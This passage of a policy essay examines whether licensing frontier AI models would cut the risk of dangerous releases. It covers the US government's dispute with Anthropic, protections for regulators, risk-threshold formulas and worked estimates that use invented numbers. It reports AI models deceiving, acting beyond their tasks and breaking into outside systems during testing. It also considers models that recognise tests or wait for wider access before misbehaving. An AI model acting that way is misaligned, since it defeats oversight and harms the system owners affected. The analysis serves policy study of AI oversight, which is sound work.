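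There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI test result, but outsiders would have no way to detect this while the centre publishes nothing.

### Whether the government retaliated against Anthropic

The claim of retaliation arose from a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic let the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for most purposes but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

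The department said it feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop working in an operation the company disliked. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Anthropic replied that its limits were only contract terms and that it had no back door or remote switch.

Hegseth had used two different laws, and two courts reached different results:

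| Question | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk? | Under a narrower law, stubbornness over contract terms does not | Under a 2018 law, any manipulation that could make a product fail, even with good motives |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
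| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| What happened to the designation? | The judge set it aside | It remains, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on the government's conduct. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. After the designation, his department kept negotiating with the company. Lin thought both were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government's entire justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them.

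The appeals court split two to one. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts, the majority accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The majority also noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, with or without a back door. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the government, arguing that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

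Neither court considered the export controls that took Fable and Mythos off the market in June. Adam Thierer saw a connection, saying in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The Cato Institute warns that export controls and supply chain labels let a White House punish any AI company it dislikes.

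The government blames the controls on Anthropic's own conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request to fix Fable seriously and that its behaviour had created distrust. Officials in three departments believed that Anthropic could have avoided the order by engaging more fully. Anthropic disputed this.

It is reasonable to suspect that the June order was retaliation, but nobody has proved it. The earlier retaliation ruling makes a hostile motive more plausible, as does Anthropic's finding that rival models which stayed on sale could do the same things as Fable. The evidence against retaliation is that the government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models fairly quickly. The official's complaint about trust concerned how the company behaved on the phone, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a model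 is safe.

The contract dispute also shows that political pressure can work against caution. The government was pressing a developer to drop restrictions the company considered necessary for safety. If the same officials had controlled model approvals, they could have offered quick approval in exchange for dropping the restrictions.

### Which protections work

A fixed term for the regulator's head would make another four-day tenure less likely, but only if the president could not end the term early. Members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation serve six-year terms, according to AIP. The White House dismissed all of them in April 2026, according to *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The president also fired a member of the NRC in 2025, years before his term ended. Congress may be unable to prevent such dismissals,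 since the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that the president can remove the sole head of a powerful executive agency at will.

Research on central banks suggests that legal independence matters less than whether politicians respect it. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover rate of governors was a better predictor of inflation.

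Publishing reasons has a more encouraging record, though it works slowly. The FDA released its reviews of aducanumab, including the statistician's objections, which showed how weak the evidence was. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later limited coverage mostly to patients in trials. Publication did not stop the approval, but it helped others reduce the harm. A court can also test reasons written at the time of a decision, as the late memo about Anthropic shows.

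Judicial review can be quick when a company has a strong case. Lin blocked one designation in March 2026, within about a month, and made the block permanent in August. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, stress that the designation failed because the record contained no reasoned basis for it. But the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April, and the case was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Plan B dispute took almost a decade. Courts also protect developers better than the public, because a company whose model is refused will sue, while people endangered by a wrong approval may not know about it or may have no right to sue. A licensing law could let outside groups challenge approvals.

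Separate funding protects a regulator from Congress but not from its own director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, who was also a White House official, declined the next payment.

The best experimental evidence on capture comes from changing who chooses and pays the examiner. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and checked their work with repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. ARI and Anthropic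 propose similar rules for AI evaluators, but the effect might be smaller because an AI evaluation is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading.

Having several regulators helped in both American cases. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did, and the EU's drug regulator refused to approve aducanumab. But European officials had also originally certified the MAX, relying largely on the FAA's work, so extra regulators add little if they merely accept the first one's findings. No other department reviewed the June order against Anthropic. A licensing law could give a second body, such as an allied country's testing institute, access to the model and the right to publish its own opinion.

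Higher pay seems to attract better staff. When a Mexican government programme advertised jobs at randomly varied salaries, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that the higher offers drew more able applicants without making them less interested in public service. The experiment tested recruitment, so it provides little evidence on how to keep an AI expert whom a developer will pay several times as much. Higher pay would not have saved Burns's job. A government that treats past work at a frontier developer as a sign of disloyalty will struggle to find people who know how these models are built.

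## Which ways of releasing a dangerous model licensing can stop

Licensing should work best when a developer knows about a danger and has decided to accept it. It can also help when someone has explained away a warning. It changes little when nobody has noticed the danger, and a rule that covers only public release does nothing about models that never come up for approval.

### Risks the company would accept

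Society's limit for an acceptable chance of danger is B / (B + H), where B is the benefit of releasing a safe model and H is the harm from releasing a dangerous one. A company would make the same calculation with its own gains and losses. Suppose it collects the whole benefit but bears only a share *s* of the harm. On average, it gains from a release if

(1 − p) × B − p × sH > 0

which is the same as

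p < B / (B + sH)

If H = 1,000 B and the company bears 1% of the harm, its expected loss from a dangerous model is 10 B. Its limit is therefore 1/11, or about 9%, while society's limit is about 0.1%.

If the regulator uses society's limit, a licence changes the outcome for models whose chance of sabotage is between that limit, 0.1%, and the company's limit, 9%. Both the company and the regulator would allow the release of a model below 0.1%, and the company would hold back a model above 9% by itself. If a company's safety staff put the chance of sabotage at 2%, that is 20 times society's limit but less than a quarter of the company's.

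The gap between a company's limit and society's is widest for the worst disasters. A company that can pay at most $50 billion bears 10% of the cost of a $500 billion disaster but only 1% of the cost of a $5 trillion one. Its limit is the same in both cases, although society's should be about ten times stricter for the larger disaster.

The 9% figure probably overstates the problem, because customers keep much of the benefit. If the company collected only 10% of B, its limit would fall to about 1%. Executives also care about more than profit, and they would die too in a disaster that killed everyone.

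Liability could narrow the gap without a licence. If courts or compulsory insurance made the company bear 10% of the harm instead of 1%, its limit would again be about 1%. But someone has to write that rule, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls liability for severe harm the hardest part of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law to pin down, noting that the proposal states it only as a single principle.

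A regulator can block a release only over risks it knows about. A company that has decided to accept a 2% risk has a reason to file a lower estimate, or to stop asking its staff for estimates. A licensing law should therefore require developers to disclose their internal risk estimates and protect the people who wrote them.

### How rivalry loosens the limit

The calculation so far assumes that a company loses nothing by waiting. If a rival would take its customers, holding back has a cost, L, and the company's limit becomes

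p < (B + L) / (B + sH)

If L equals B, the limit doubles to about 18%. If the company also believes that half of its expected losses would happen anyway because of a rival's model, for instance through a disaster that hurt the whole industry, the limit rises to about 33%.

Developers describe this pressure themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost". The company wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had discussed at a staff meeting the idea of a joint pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult.

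A licence could help here even if officials rarely refused a model. When every American developer has to pass the same review, a company that waits loses fewer customers, so L shrinks. Under OpenAI's November proposal, developers would agree on limits on AI capability and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, all of which a licensing statute would have to settle.

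The government may feel pressure from foreign competition as strongly as the company does, and a licence does not remove that pressure. If W is the value officials place on not losing ground to another country, the highest chance of danger they would accept is (B + W) / (B + H). With H = 1,000 B, they would accept a 1% chance if W were nine times B, the model's ordinary benefit. If W were 90 times B, they would accept about 9%, the same as the company, and the licence would not stop any model the company would have released.

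American politicians and companies often talk about AI in these terms. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, OpenAI said it wanted "an American-led version of AI" to prevail over an authoritarian one. Its November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, describes countries as having a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. CSIS says the federal government opposes state rules on frontier AI because it worries about overregulation and discouraging development.

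In 2026 the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market and delayed one of OpenAI's, though all three were among the strongest American models. So officials will sometimes give up part of a lead, at least when they fear that foreign spies or criminals will use a model. Nobody yet knows whether they would do the same because a model might be misaligned.

### Warnings that someone explained away

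Even without better tests, a regulator can improve on the developer's judgement if it is less inclined to believe a convenient explanation. METR's reviews of Anthropic give some evidence that outside review helps. In May, METR criticised the company's staff survey and also thought that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up in AI research before full automation. By November, METR had concluded that a speed-up was under way.

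Later in the year, METR compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

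Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it made readers more confident than the company was. A regulator should therefore have a right to see the internal version of a safety report, including the range of estimates.

OpenAI gave the clearest public example of a company taking a warning seriously. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

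Beaumont (2026) adds in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, which was a hard trade-off commercially. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

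Even without a licensing law, a developer can find signs of misalignment, believe them and cancel a launch. If companies always did this, a regulator reading the same results would add little.

But one cancelled launch can't show that they always do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell. It confirmed the cancellation the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety. OpenAI set the standard itself, so outsiders don't know how far short the model fell or whether the company would apply the same standard when under less pressure. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

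The public record is also likely to be skewed, because a cancelled flagship model makes the news, whereas a warning that a team dismissed usually stays inside the company unless something goes wrong. Something did go wrong at OpenAI earlier in 2026, when its engineers missed the significance of early signs and its agents then broke into outside systems.

Resignations are another source of evidence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls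 and that it slowed down when necessary.

Robinson's departure is especially relevant to licensing because officials would rely heavily on the kind of report he wrote. However, neither resignation proves that a company buried a finding or released a model it should have held back. People who leave may also be more worried than those who stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. The disagreement may therefore be about how much risk to accept rather than what the evidence shows.

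At present, an employee who thinks a launch is unsafe may have to choose between complaining internally and resigning publicly. A licensing law could let safety staff send objections directly to the regulator and require the company to answer them before the model is approved.

An outside reviewer can still miss warnings that the company leaves out. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. If the crucial warning reached the regulator in 70% of cases, and officials acted on it in 70% of those, they would stop about half of the dangerous releases in which a company had discounted a warning.

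### Dangers that nobody found

If no test has revealed a model's danger, even a completely independent official who applied society's limit on acceptable risk would approve it, because there would be no evidence for the developer to hide or explain away, or for the regulator to weigh. A review could even do harm if customers took approval as proof of safety and gave the model more access to their systems than they otherwise would.

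Independent tests help to the extent that they catch dangers the developer's tests miss. A model that recognises the developer's tests will probably recognise many of the regulator's too, so it is reasonable to assume that the licence stops only a small share of the dangers the developer misses, perhaps 15%.

A presumption of refusal could stop more dangerous releases, because officials would restrict any model capable of causing a catastrophe without having to find the danger first. If half of the dangerous models that passed every test were that capable, the rule would keep at least that half out of unrestricted use. It would also restrict every safe model with that capability, which is a serious drawback when dangerous models are rare.

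Approving a release in stages is cheaper. It could expose a model that misbehaves in unusual situations, but it protects much less against one that deliberately waits for wider access before misbehaving.

### Dangerous models inside the company

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the four break-ins involving Anthropic's models all happened during testing. A licence that applied only to public release would not have stopped any of them.

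S. 2938, the testing bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, has this gap. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an article from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, warmly supports the bill but argues that developers should also have to disclose information before they begin training a model and before they use it internally, because otherwise officials can't know with confidence what companies have built until they release it. It also argues that superintelligence would threaten everyone even before its developer put it to use.

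METR's November assessment of Anthropic makes the criticism more urgent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A small team spent 11 weeks interviewing roughly 15 employees and examining model performance, computing power, staffing and staff surveys. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

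The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

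Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones.

A review that applies only to public release also covers less of the danger as research speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a 60-day wait leaves the approved model as far behind the company's internal one as a 120-day wait would have before. Meanwhile, the company can use the newer model to write code, run experiments and train its successor. A misaligned model used this way could do lasting damage even if it is never released. Delaying only public release would also give developers a reason to keep their best models internal for longer.

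Developers already treat internal use as a separate source of risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. They start with isolated test environments and add alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in OpenAI's frontier training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says the pause covered the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

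OpenAI chose to pause, and it could choose differently next time. After the July incident, Representative Houchin supported the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that such events "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement published by Representative Trahan's office. Disclosure would let officials learn about a problem, but they would also need the power to stop internal use. A developer licence suits this better than approval of individual models because officials could enforce its conditions before anyone proposed a release. Those conditions could cover isolation, monitoring and the kinds of research a model may do unsupervised.

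### Stolen, foreign and open-weight models

A model that officials have refused to approve can still do harm if someone steals its parameters, removes its safeguards and runs it elsewhere. A licence can reduce this risk only through security conditions that apply from the start of training. A review just before launch comes too late, because the parameters may have been worth stealing for months.

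American licensing would also have little power over most foreign developers. A law could require them to get approval before selling to Americans, and could stop American cloud companies from hosting unapproved models. That would keep most businesses from using a model that was refused approval, but it would not stop a foreign company from using it in its own country or a determined criminal from downloading its parameters. A MIRI author thinks monitoring and restraining developers within the United States is not enough, and wants the government to plan for international agreements and ways to verify them.

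In December 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories and were some months behind the best closed ones. Refusing to license a leading American model would therefore mostly delay the spread of its abilities, not prevent it permanently. If the lag were six months, a one-year refusal would keep an ability out of circulation for only the first six months, after which a downloadable model would have it. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair software or prepare for attacks.

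A foreign model may not have the same unintended aims as the American model that officials refused to approve. But developers in different countries use similar training methods, so their models could have similar faults. If they do, refusing the American model would remove one source of danger but leave others.

A domestic licence might still make agreement with other countries easier. A MIRI author argues that American institutions for regulating AI would make the United States more credible in negotiations. In September, OpenAI promised to advocate for compatible international approaches, including standards for when development should slow or stop. A government could ask for such a standard more credibly if it already restrained its own companies.

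Some domestic developers would also try to avoid the rule. A company might train just below the compute threshold, call a launch to thousands of selected customers a "test", or release a model through a foreign subsidiary. Officials can close some of these gaps by defining deployment broadly and extending the rule to designated models below the threshold.

### A worked estimate

The table combines the routes in a simple calculation, using invented numbers throughout. It divides the total risk from dangerous models into 100 points and multiplies each route's share by the fraction that a licence covering only external deployment would remove.

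The fraction for accepted risk is 60%. This would be right if 80% of the risk came from models that exceeded the regulator's limit but not the company's, and officials kept to their limit three-quarters of the time. The other 20% would come from models that looked safe enough to satisfy both limits but turned out to be dangerous.

| Route | Fraction removed | Share if most danger goes undetected | Points removed | Share if companies accept more of it | Points removed |
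|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 20 | 3 |
| Discounted | 50% | 20 | 10 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Accepted | 60% | 20 | 12 | 45 | 27 |
| Outside the licence | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | **29.5** | 100 | **42.5** |

The licence removes 29.5% of the risk in one case and 42.5% in the other, although its effectiveness against any given route is the same in both. Moving ten points of risk from the undetected route to the accepted route adds 4.5 points to the reduction. People who agree about how competent a regulator would be can therefore disagree about licensing if they disagree about what companies know when they release a model.

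Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Changed assumption | Reduction if most danger goes undetected | Reduction if companies accept more of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 42.5% |
| Officials adopt the company's limit, so the licence removes no accepted risk | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Officials see or act on fewer warnings, so it removes 25% of discounted risk | 24.5% | 36.3% |
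| A presumption of refusal raises the fraction of undetected risk removed to 50% | 47% | 49.5% |
| The licence also covers internal deployment and removes half of the outside risk | 34.5% | 47.5% |
| Risk outside the licence is 40 points instead of 10, and the other shares shrink in proportion | 19.7% | 28.3% |

The 10 points for risk outside the licence may be much too low, given how many of the known incidents in 2026 happened during testing. But those incidents may overstate the share, because testers often remove safeguards and look hard for problems, and a released model has far more opportunities to do harm. If the true share were 40 points, and extending the licence to internal use removed half of that risk, the reductions would rise to about 40% and 48%.

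The most important assumption is that officials will be stricter than the company. If they aren't, the reduction shrinks by 27 points when companies knowingly accept much of the danger, the largest change in the table. The drop would probably be larger in practice, because officials as eager for a launch as the developer would also tend to believe its explanations for bad results. If the licence removed no accepted or discounted risk, the reduction would fall to 7.5% in one case and 3% in the other.
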